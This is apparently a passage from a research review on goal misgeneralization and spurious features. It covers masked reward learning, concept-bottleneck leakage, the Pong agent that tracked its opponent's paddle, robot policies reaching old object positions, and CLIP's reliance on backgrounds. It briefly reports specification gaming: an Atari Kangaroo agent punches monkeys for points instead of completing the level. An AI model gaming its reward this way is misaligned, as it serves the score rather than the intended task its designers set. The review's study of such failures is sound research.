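ReCouPLe has to learn which features belong in the remainder. Masked IRL, the method by Minyoung Hwang and colleagues that randomizes irrelevant parts of a robot's situation, gets them from a language model instead. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. For each instruction and demonstration, GPT-4o gives every variable j in the robot's situation a value mⱼ, which is 1 if the variable is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Training then minimizes

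loss = demonstration loss + λ × masking loss,

where the masking loss is the average over demonstrations of

Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with noise in variable j) − r(s)|.

Here r(s) is the reward for situation s under the given instruction. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the penalty for relevant variables, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to fitting the demonstrations. When a relevant and an irrelevant variable fit the demonstrations equally well, as with the cubes, even a small λ is enough to favor the relevant one. If the irrelevant variable fits better, λ has to be large enough to outweigh that advantage.

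This is a soft mask, because the reward model still receives every variable. A hard mask sets the irrelevant ones to zero, which comes closer to a concept bottleneck. The difference matters when the language model makes a mistake. If the instruction is to keep a mug upright and GPT-4o wrongly marks the gripper's rotation as irrelevant, a hard mask removes the information the reward model needs to detect tilt. Under a soft mask, the reward model is penalized for using the rotation, but it can still learn to do so if that fits the demonstrations well enough to outweigh the penalty.

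In simulation, reward models with either kind of mask did better than one that only received the instruction as input, provided the masks were correct. With GPT-4o's masks, hard masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while soft masking still did better than no masking. But the leniency that makes soft masking less sensitive to mistakes also lets the reward model keep using an irrelevant variable if that variable fits the demonstrations well enough.

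The group also tested instructions that left something out. Some omitted the object, as in "Stay away", and others gave only the object, as in "Table". Another language model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and filled in what was missing. If the arm had made a detour around the table, for example, "Stay away" became "Stay away from the table". The correct instruction was among the model's suggestions 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instructions also improved the masks:

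| Instruction | Variables marked relevant that really were | Relevant variables that the mask included |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the variables marked as relevant were irrelevant. The penalty doesn't apply to those variables, so the reward model can still rely on them if they happen to match the demonstrations.

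When tested on preferences that were new to it, Masked IRL with clarified instructions predicted the better of two movements 21.4% more often than the model with ambiguous instructions and no masks. That comparison combines the effects of clarifying and masking. It also slightly overstates the method's performance, because Masked IRL was trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

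Clarification works when the demonstration contains the information missing from the words. If the arm avoids both the laptop and the person, "Stay away" could refer to either, and GPT-5 was instructed to return every reading that fits. If the two were side by side in every demonstration, the method could not determine which one mattered.

The results carried over to a real robot arm, for which two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The movements that the learned reward ranked highest fell short of the best available ones, but the shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than without masks. With correct masks it was 59.4% smaller, so a better language model could narrow the gap between GPT-4o's masks and correct ones.

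### Asking a language model to find the confound

All these methods depend on someone naming the relevant feature, but designers may not realize that two features are confounded. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, asked GPT-4 to find the problem. In their version of the cheese maze, the cheese appeared at random within a region in the top right corner. They varied the region's size from 1, where the cheese never moved, to 10.

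They trained an agent for two-thirds of the usual time, then gave GPT-4 a text description of the mazes and the agent's routes and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the problem that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The answers also listed other possible problems. In one, variation in the cheese's location was the second of eight suggestions, alongside moving walls and fake cheeses, so a person still had to decide which to pursue.

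Nait El Barj and Sautory then put the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 routes. They had GPT-4 choose the better route in each of 1,800 pairs. Because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever route was listed second, they asked about every pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it in place of the original reward for the last third of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes, with the cheese in its usual region.

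For seven of the ten region sizes, the agent trained this way found randomly placed cheese more often than an agent trained on the original reward throughout. For the other three, the two agents found it about equally often. The largest gain was at size 4. With larger regions, the agent already learned to look for cheese from the original reward.

There was no gain at size 1. The reward model had learned from mazes where the cheese and the corner were in different places, so it could in principle distinguish them. But the agent was training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so both goals led to the same behaviour and the same score.

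This limits what the experiment shows about language. GPT-4's most useful contribution was the suggestion to move the cheese, which produced the separating mazes that the reward model needed. After that, it supplied ordinary preferences. In the paper's example of the labelling prompt, GPT-4 also had to justify each choice, but the reward model didn't learn from the justifications. If the original reward had been available in the new mazes, training the agent there would have been simpler. The method is meant for cases where that reward isn't available or the designers can't change the training environment.

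GPT-4 was better at judging routes through a maze than at finding them. It correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, half of which were successful routes, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of them needing three moves or fewer. This gap suggests that a language model can sometimes supervise behaviour it couldn't produce. GPT-4's feedback would still contain many errors, since it misjudged 23% of the routes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks.

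### Language as a training signal or as a route

Unlike the agents and reward models above, the L3 system in *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) has to base every decision on a written description. Andreas et al. first trained a model to judge whether an image matches a description. To learn a new concept from four example images, L3 generates several candidate descriptions, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and keeps the one that best fits the examples. It then classifies new images using that description alone.

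L3 classified 70% of test images correctly, compared with 64% for a similar model that compared images directly. Training that second model to predict descriptions as well left its score at 64%. On a text-editing task, where the models had to infer a rule from five examples, L3 scored 76%, against 62% for the model without language and 59% for the one that predicted descriptions. These results favoured having a model reach its answers through language over using language only as a training signal.

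Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their model learned to predict descriptions during training but classified new images without them. They compared it with L3 on similar images of coloured shapes and on photographs of birds.

| Model | Coloured shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6% | 58.0% |
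| L3, which classifies through a description | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| Mu and colleagues' model, which only predicts descriptions in training | 67.3% | 61.2% |

The two uses of language worked about equally well on the coloured shapes, but on the birds, classifying through a description was worse than using no language at all. The models learned from only 20 descriptions of each species, and L3 sometimes produced descriptions with the wrong colours or broken grammar. Any mistake in the description carried over to the classification, whereas Mu and colleagues' model generated no text when it classified.

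Mu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why language had failed earlier as a training signal. Andreas and colleagues' model used one network for the example images and another for the image it had to classify. Only the first network learned to predict descriptions, so language shaped only one side of the comparison. In Mu and colleagues' model, a single network processed both kinds of image. This suggests that Lampinen and colleagues' approach, too, will work only if the agent makes its decisions using the features that the explanations shaped.

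The benefit also depended on the content of the descriptions, though not equally in both tasks. Descriptions taken from other images lowered accuracy for the coloured shapes, but for the birds, the model given them did no worse than the one without language. Descriptions reduced to their colour words, or stripped of them, helped less than the full descriptions.

Both studies measured how well models learn new concepts from a few examples, where many wrong rules also fit, so the gains show that language can help a model choose among such rules. Neither study deliberately confounded features in training and then separated them in a test, so the results don't show whether a model would choose shape over colour if the two had always gone together.

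A model that only learns to predict descriptions can still base its decisions on a feature that no description mentions. This is harder for a model that has to act on a description, but more than one description can fit its training, just as more than one goal can fit a reward. Andreas and colleagues also trained an agent to find treasure buried at a fixed distance and direction from some landmark. The agent tried 100 descriptions of where to dig and kept the one that earned the most reward. If a heart and a star had always stood side by side, a description based on either could have led the agent to the treasure.

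The description isn't always a reliable account of the decision either. L3 often classified images correctly even though its descriptions rarely matched the true concept. Sometimes several descriptions fitted the examples, and sometimes a partly correct one, such as one that got only the circle right, was enough. The treasure-hunting agent also kept training after it had chosen a description, which could change how it acted on the same words.

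## Do concept bottlenecks keep decisions on the intended concepts?

A concept bottleneck model computes f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns an input x, such as an image, into scores for named concepts, and the decision stage f turns those scores into an output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses the example of grading arthritis, where one concept is "bone spurs" and the output is the severity of the disease. A doctor who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can change it and see what the model then predicts. Overall, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

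Engineers can train the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, the concept predictor learns from images with concept labels. The decision stage learns from the true labels and never receives the predictor's scores.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the decision stage then learns from its scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing decision error + λ × concept error.

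The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter in training. If λ is 0, the model is an ordinary network, and nothing makes the scores match the concepts they are named after. If λ is small, training can reshape the scores in whatever way improves the decisions.

A bottleneck solves the cube problem only if colour isn't on the list and doesn't leak through the size scores. Either condition can fail.

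### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on Pong and eight other Atari games. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose each move in three steps:

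1. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, such as the ball and the two paddles. Each entry gives properties such as the object's type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Formulas written by people turn these properties into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses a move from the relations. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one object is more than 15 pixels to the left of another.

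The third step starts out as a small neural network, which learns by reinforcement learning. An algorithm converts it into a tree after training.

The bottleneck didn't hurt performance in Pong. The SCoBot averaged 17.2 and an ordinary deep network averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play.

When the group read the tree, however, they found that the agent largely ignored the ball and chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. The group recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6% and a Spearman correlation of 99.5%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

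To check this reading, the group made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBot and the ordinary deep agent fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the deep agent's problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent playing for the right reasons.

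The group then removed the opponent from the list of objects. An agent trained on the shorter list could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden, and scored 17.5 in the ordinary game. It won points with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test for a misdirected goal because it removes the feature the agent was following. The agent then has nothing left to pursue competently, so its random play looks more like a capability failure. The group also built a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. The agent can still see both the ball and the opponent, but their heights no longer move together. The group counts the results from this version as further evidence against trusting the importance maps.

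The bottleneck did not prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. The concept list included both the ball and the opponent under their ordinary names, and the agent learned to rely on the opponent. But the bottleneck made the problem visible and easy to correct. The group could find the mistake by reading the tree, before anyone had thought of a test for it, and could fix it by deleting one entry. The problem had gone unnoticed even though Pong is one of the best-known games in the field. This is an advantage over the other methods so far, most of which need someone to suspect the confound in advance.

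But a person had to recognise that the agent shouldn't follow the opponent's paddle and decide to remove it. That decision isn't always obvious, because a good human player watches the opponent in order to aim away from it, and the repaired agent can't do that. This didn't measurably hurt the agent's performance in Pong. In a game that can't be won without watching the opponent, removing it would cause a different failure, and a penalty like the soft masks used in reward learning might work better.

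The experiment also made the first step easy by taking the object list from the game's memory, so "ball" always referred to the ball. To imitate a less reliable detector, the group made 5% of detections fail and added random errors, typically of about three pixels, to the positions. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned to play about as well in every game except Kangaroo. But a detector could also consistently attach a name to the wrong thing, which is probably harder to cope with than random errors.

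The trees exposed a different problem in Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo. The agent stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which earns more points. This is specification gaming, since the reward itself was wrong. The named objects also helped here, because the group could use their positions to add a reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo. With that reward, the agent completed the level.

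### A tree that followed the wall

The trees in the Pong study are converted copies of a neural network, and a copy can behave differently from the original. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) measured how much reward agents lost in such conversions. For trees produced after training, the loss was between 2.5 and 3.4 standard deviations (above 0.8 counts as large). The loss was close to zero for the paper's own method, SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly, so the tree that people read is the policy that learned the task.

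One SYMPOL agent had to cross a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task consistently, but its decision tree showed that it had essentially learned to follow the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and to avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. Ordinary neural networks got stuck too, but nobody could have predicted that by reading them.

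The researchers fixed the problem by retraining the agent with the goal and the lava in random places. With the new tree, the agent identified the goal and walked into it. Deleting a concept wouldn't have helped here, because an agent that can't see walls or lava can't do the task. As with GPT-4's suggestion to move the cheese, the readable description helped people see which training levels were missing.

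A policy is practical to read only if it is small. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, while the deeper of the converted trees had about 290. But small trees perform worse in tasks that involve physics. In a game about landing a spacecraft, SYMPOL's average score was −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that tree-based models also struggle with images and text. A robot with a camera would therefore need another system to turn its images into concepts first.

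### Letting a language model choose what the policy sees

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose features before training starts. The system first describes the scene in text, as a list of objects with their colours or textures. For a command such as "Bring me the red heart", it then asks GPT-4, yes or no, whether each of 29 object types and 81 colours and textures could describe the target. An image editor turns the pixels of every matching object white and everything else black. The policy learns to imitate demonstrations from this black-and-white image and never receives the command.

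Suppose the command is "pick up the larger cube". GPT-4 should answer yes for cubes and for every colour, and the policy would then receive an image of two white shapes on a black background. Without colour in the image, the policy could still choose by position, so if the larger cube had always been on the left, it might learn to go left. The method also can't mark "larger", because GPT-4 judges each type and colour separately. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as relative position are hard to express in this form.

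In simulation, a robot arm had to move, rotate or sweep objects. Some commands named the object, while others required background knowledge, such as "Bring me something to drink water out of". With either 10 or 50 demonstrations, policies trained on the masked images succeeded more often than policies given the full image and the command. GPT-4's choices worked about as well as those of 18 human participants, who needed much more time.

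These results don't isolate the effect of the mask, because the chosen features also determined which objects appeared in the demonstrations. The training scenes for the drinking command, for example, contained pans, bowls and containers in every colour. That variety alone would make a policy less likely to rely on colour.

In a more informative experiment, the group trained policies on objects in only some colours, such as red and blue, and tested them on objects in other colours or with an extra object in the scene. The masked policies did better than an imitation method designed to handle such changes. So did a version that received both the mask and the original image, even though it could have used the colours in the image. But no colour in training identified the correct object by itself, so relying on colour would have helped less during training than in the cube example.

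If GPT-4 leaves out a feature the task needs, the target disappears from the image and the policy can't succeed. If it includes too many features, objects that should be hidden stay visible. GPT-4 made both mistakes with "Bring me a vowel with multiple colors on it". It left out tiles and red swirls, so a tiled letter A would have been invisible. It also included plain yellow, so a plain yellow A would have looked just like a correct target. If both were in the scene, the policy would have had no way to distinguish them, although Peng and colleagues treat extra features mainly as a cause of slower learning.

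One version of the method lets a person correct GPT-4's list before training, but people make mistakes too. The experimenters' answer key for "a consonant with a warm color" omitted the letter T, which GPT-4 had included.

The group also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to fetch fruit and throw away drinks. It completed both tasks consistently after one demonstration of each. Most failures came from the component that names objects. It sometimes couldn't describe an object that the system had already outlined, so the object was missing from the list GPT-4 selects from.

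### How colour can pass through a score for size

Peng and colleagues' masks contain only black and white pixels, and the Pong agent received exact coordinates. Most concept bottleneck models instead use scores between 0 and 1, which make leakage possible. For example, a concept predictor might score how likely each cube is to be large, with 0.5 as the dividing line.

| Cube | Score for "large" | Rounded score |
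|---|---|---|
| Large red | 0.97 | 1 |
| Large blue | 0.91 | 1 |
| Small red | 0.09 | 0 |
| Small blue | 0.03 | 0 |

The predictor classifies every cube's size correctly, so checking its accuracy would reveal no problem. A decision stage can still pick out the red cubes by selecting scores above 0.94 or between 0.06 and 0.5. If the four kinds of cube are equally common, the true size carries 1 bit of information and the exact score carries 2. The extra bit is the colour, which rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes.

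Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this soon after the method appeared. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, they trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays through a single concept at a time. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from each concept's true value, which gave average errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their concept scores must have contained information beyond the concept itself. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, much closer to those from the true values. The researchers concluded that independent training might be the only variant that works as intended.

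Margeloiu and colleagues also used importance maps to see which parts of bird photographs affected the prediction of each concept. The maps for "leg color" didn't highlight the leg, even in an independently trained model. The researchers warn that such maps may not suit these models, and the Pong study gives another reason to be careful with them.

Leakage doesn't require joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) demonstrated this by using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no, which gave no information about whether a digit was odd. The researchers trained the concept predictor before the decision stage, which still classified 69% of the digits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.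 This was possible because the concept predictor's scores depended on how far each image was from the boundary between yes and no, so different digits received different degrees of "no".

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another of the group's experiments, the right answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck contained only two. A network that received the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the missing concept. Adding an unlabelled third score to hold that information didn't reliably help. It often failed to match the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the other two.

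Rounding the concept scores is the obvious remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data where the concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with exact scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when the concepts are uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded concepts with no meaning can capture a surprising amount of information if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million possible combinations, so a long list could encode colour even if no concept on it referred to colour.

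Havasi and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts the concepts one after another and can include a side channel for information missing from the concept list. The side channel keeps that information out of the concept scores, but it also means that decisions no longer depend only on the concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Recent work has tried to measure leakage directly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a concept's predicted score reveals about the right answer with what its true value reveals. For a concept with true value c, predicted score ĉ and right answer y, their concepts-task leakage is

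CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Suppose the right answer in the table above is "take the red cubes". The true size gives 0 bits of information about that answer and the exact score gives 1, so CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. With rounded scores, CTL is 0. A companion measure compares how much information the concepts carry about one another.

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. The group trained two models on images of coloured shapes, and both had perfect accuracy, to three decimal places, on the concepts and the answers. When the group replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model still got every answer right, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33% because its decision stage relied on details of the scores that the true values lack.

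Parisini and colleagues also varied the conditions to find out what causes leakage. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Models with an incomplete list of concepts leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Seven of nine kinds of model whose decision stage was too simple for the task also leaked more, because part of that stage's computation then had to be built into the concept scores.

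*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a case that looks much like reliance on a spurious feature. A model's score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model classify people as male. The paper proposes a test that uses only the concepts whose true values are least related to the answer. If the model's scores for these concepts predict the answer much better than the true values do, the scores contain information beyond the concepts.

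A model can get a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, with a CTL of 0.0017 against 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck, but that design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Leakage scores are also estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their own measure depended on which classifier they used to compute it.

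A more basic problem for goal misgeneralization is that CTL cannot detect a hidden feature that always occurs with the named concept in the data. Suppose the data contain only large red cubes and small blue ones, and the right answer is to take the large red cube. The true size then predicts the answer perfectly, so the concept scores cannot add any information about it. CTL is therefore 0 whatever the concept predictor has learned, even if its score for "large" measures only redness.

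The same limit applies to remedies that restrict what a score can contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised form of the information bottleneck, a training method that preserves information about one chosen factor and compresses the rest. If the factor is "large" and every large cube is red, a score that encodes only redness satisfies that objective as well as one that encodes only size.

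### Whether some leakage is worth having

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck throws away information the task needs. In this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information missing from the list and leaves the information about each named concept in a known place, where people can change it.

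In the main experiment, models identified bird species from 22 named concepts. A strict, independently trained bottleneck was 47.6% accurate. Another model, which also used 500 unnamed values, was 73.3% accurate. Its training penalized mistakes it made after the true concept values had replaced its own. As a result, correcting its concepts improved its predictions, which often isn't the case for leaky models.

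The leaky model also seemed to use the named concepts much as the strict one did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the average was only 2.01.

Parisini and colleagues are more suspicious of such models. In a popular design that represents each concept as a long vector instead of a single number, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. Most of that accuracy therefore can't have depended on the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to check first whether the true concept values are enough to predict the answer. They advise against using a bottleneck for that task if the values aren't enough and nobody can supply more concepts.

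Espinosa Zarlenga measured accuracy on bird photographs from the same collection used for training, and a model could get some of those right by using the background. The paper acknowledges that leakage may let models exploit spurious features but treats this as a general weakness of neural networks. However, someone who adopts a bottleneck to prevent goal misgeneralization does so precisely to stop the model from exploiting such features. Delfosse and colleagues deliberately left unnamed channels out of their agents so that people could understand the agents' decisions.

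A leak is harmful if the designer left colour out of the concept list on purpose, because it lets the agent go back to choosing red cubes. But if the designer forgot to include size, a leak may be the only way the agent can learn the task. The check that Parisini and colleagues recommend can't distinguish these cases when the training data are confounded. A list containing only colour would pass, because colour identifies the larger cube every time in training.

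## Do words keep picking out the same things in new settings?

In robot training data, an object's name and its position usually go together. A robot told to pick up the milk can look for the milk or go to where the milk always stood, and either works in every demonstration. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* separated the two in five simulated LIBERO tasks. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the robot first closed its gripper. Five of the six models closed it at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42.

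This test can't show whether the arm returned to that place because of the name or the scene, since both had always been paired with it. The researchers therefore kept the scenes the same and asked for a different object. The table gives the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place.

| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Place where the named object stood in training | The named object |
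|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

The top three models mostly ignored the new instruction. The π models used it, but they moved the arm to where the named object used to be. If butter now stands where the soup was, "soup" makes the gripper close on the butter. The sceptics predicted this kind of error for "coin", with the word picking out the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin.

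*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) reports that a familiar noun can also trigger the action it accompanied in training, even when the verb in the instruction changes. For example, a robot that has only ever opened drawers might open one when told to close it.

### Whether the robot can still find the object

A robot that goes to the wrong place may still have found the right object in its camera image. To check, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* measured attention, the mechanism that controls how much one part of a network's input draws on another. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying π0.5, π0 and π0-FAST, showed a similar shift, but π0 and π0-FAST did not.

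Averaged over nine objects, π0.5's attention to a moved object was 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named that object, and 1.3 times when it named another. In the four other models measured, attention to the object was only 0.8 to 1.5 times the image average when the instruction named it.

The difference between the three π models existed before they were trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, so those confounded demonstrations can't have caused it. It seems that pretraining on text and images can supply a word's meaning, as the optimists expect, but later training on robot data can weaken it.

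Attention to an object doesn't prove that the object's location affects the movement. To test whether it does, the researchers blocked the two routes through which the instruction can influence π0.5's actions. The movement draws on the instruction directly, and it also draws on image features that have taken in the instruction.

With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. (This count is lower than the 42 above because it excludes objects moved to a place the robot knew from other tasks.) Blocking the route through the image reduced the count to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The robot could therefore find the object and was already using that information, but the direct route usually sent the arm to the old place. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes led to the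 same place there, so training created no pressure to use one rather than the other.

The remedy strengthens the influence of one route and removes that of the other:

final movement = v + a × (v − v without the image route) − b × (v − v without the direct route).

Here v is the robot's normal movement, a is 5 and b is 1. Suppose the soup has moved to the left, and the arm would normally move 3 cm to the right. It would move 4 cm to the right without the image route, and 1 cm to the left without the direct route. Counting right as positive, the final movement is 3 + 5 × (3 − 4) − (3 + 1) = −6, or 6 cm to the left.

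Across all ten LIBERO object tasks with objects exchanged, this method raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. π0.5 never reached the moved milk without the method, but reached it in 46 of 50 episodes with it. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method needs no retraining, but the researchers chose a and b partly using starting positions that were also in the evaluation.

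The method can't help if the model no longer connects the name to the object. For barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention showed little preference for the named object, and the method didn't improve its reaching. Distance also matters, as the robot still reached only half of the objects that moved more than 30 cm.

Strengthening the whole instruction can make this problem worse, because a robot that relies more on its instructions also relies more on any wrong meanings it has attached to them. Counterfactual action guidance exaggerates the difference between the robot's actions with and without the instruction. With it, π0.5 reached the moved soup in only 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter in the soup's old place.

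### How a caption absorbs a background

Many methods for agents take word meanings from pretrained encoders such as CLIP, although Kim and colleagues got their best results in CoinRun only after adapting CLIP to the game. These encoders are trained on far more varied scenes than a robot encounters, but they can also link words to the wrong features.

CLIP learns by contrastive training. For each image in a batch, training makes the image's vector more similar to the vector for its own caption and less similar to the vectors for the other captions.

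The captions don't show which part of the image each word describes. If a batch contains a polar bear on snow and a flamingo in water, associating "ice bear" with snow helps match the right caption just as well as associating it with the animal.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, proved that this happens in a simplified, linear version of CLIP when the background is a strong enough signal. Suppose there are two animals, each with a usual background. The animal's own signal has strength 1 and variance σ², the background has strength μ, and p is the share of training photographs with the usual background. When an animal appears against the other one's background, the average score in favour of the right caption is proportional to

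(1 + σ²) − (2μp − 1).

If σ² = 1, μ = 2 and p = 0.95, this is 2 − 2.8 = −0.8, so the model tends to choose the wrong animal. If the background is half as strong (μ = 1), it is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the model tends to choose the right one. On the usual background the two terms have the same sign, so ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal the problem.

The group also fine-tuned CLIP on images in which each kind of object had its own background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed in testing, CLIP was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. Captions that named the background colour as well as the object didn't help. This is evidence against the idea that describing a confound is enough to keep it separate from the intended feature.

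### How much real encoders rely on backgrounds

Wang and colleagues built a test set called CounterAnimal from about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each shown against an "easy" background and a "hard" one. One CLIP model recognized polar bears 97.6% of the time on snow but only 70.9% on grass. CLIP models of one common design were 14 to 21 percentage points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, depending on their training data. For a network of the same design trained on labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the gap was 10 points. Larger CLIP models and more carefully filtered training data reduced the gap, but adding data alone didn't reliably do so.

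The comparison with ImageNet models is hard to trust because the researchers chose the easy and hard backgrounds based on where a CLIP model succeeded and failed. If they had chosen photographs based on an ImageNet model's errors instead, the comparison might well have favoured CLIP.

Researchers also disagree about how many of the errors come from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone can't explain the gaps. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) applied a new kind of importance map to CLIP and attributed only 6.2% of its errors on easy photographs and 7.3% on hard ones to the background. More often, CLIP relied on the animal itself but confused it with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. Hard photographs could also differ in pose, as some of the flamingo photographs did.

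Agarwal and colleagues tried to vary only the background by using an image editor to place objects from 33 categories against 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no loss in some categories and a loss of more than 50 points in others. Editing can introduce other changes, and an unusual background might lower accuracy by making an object harder to see rather than by being associated with a wrong answer. Even so, the drop is large enough that backgrounds are hard to dismiss as a minor problem.

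Tests with only two possible answers show more directly when the background misleads the model. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested whether CLIP could tell spiders from crabs. For spiders on a beach, it was right about 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The paper also found that CLIP had learned features of the animals themselves, but as with π0.5, this information didn't always determine the answer.

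Ambiguous or unusual wording can also cause errors. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failures in CLIP models, including confusion between the two meanings of "crane" and difficulty with compound names such as "Egyptian cat". CLIP resisted spurious visual features better than simple classifiers trained on labels, but it did much worse when a word was ambiguous or an image contained misleading writing. An instruction to "move away from the crane" could therefore fail even if nothing in the background misled the model.

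### Whether language or variety makes encoders robust

CLIP attracted attention partly because it handled new kinds of photographs much better than earlier models. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test with new pictures, most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy and CLIP lost about 6. That looked like evidence that learning from language produces more reliable concepts.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested this by recovering the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They could then train one model on captions and another on category labels, with the same images. To compare models that differed in overall accuracy, they used

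effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − expected accuracy of an ImageNet model with the same score on the old test.

Effective robustness is how much better a model does on a new test than its score on the old test predicts. If ImageNet models that score 70% on the old test usually score 58% on the new one, a model that scores 70% on the old test and 64% on the new one has an effective robustness of 6 points. Training on captions gave no advantage over training on labels. Large gains came only from a more varied set of images. The group concluded that language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers use varied images from the web without labelling each one.

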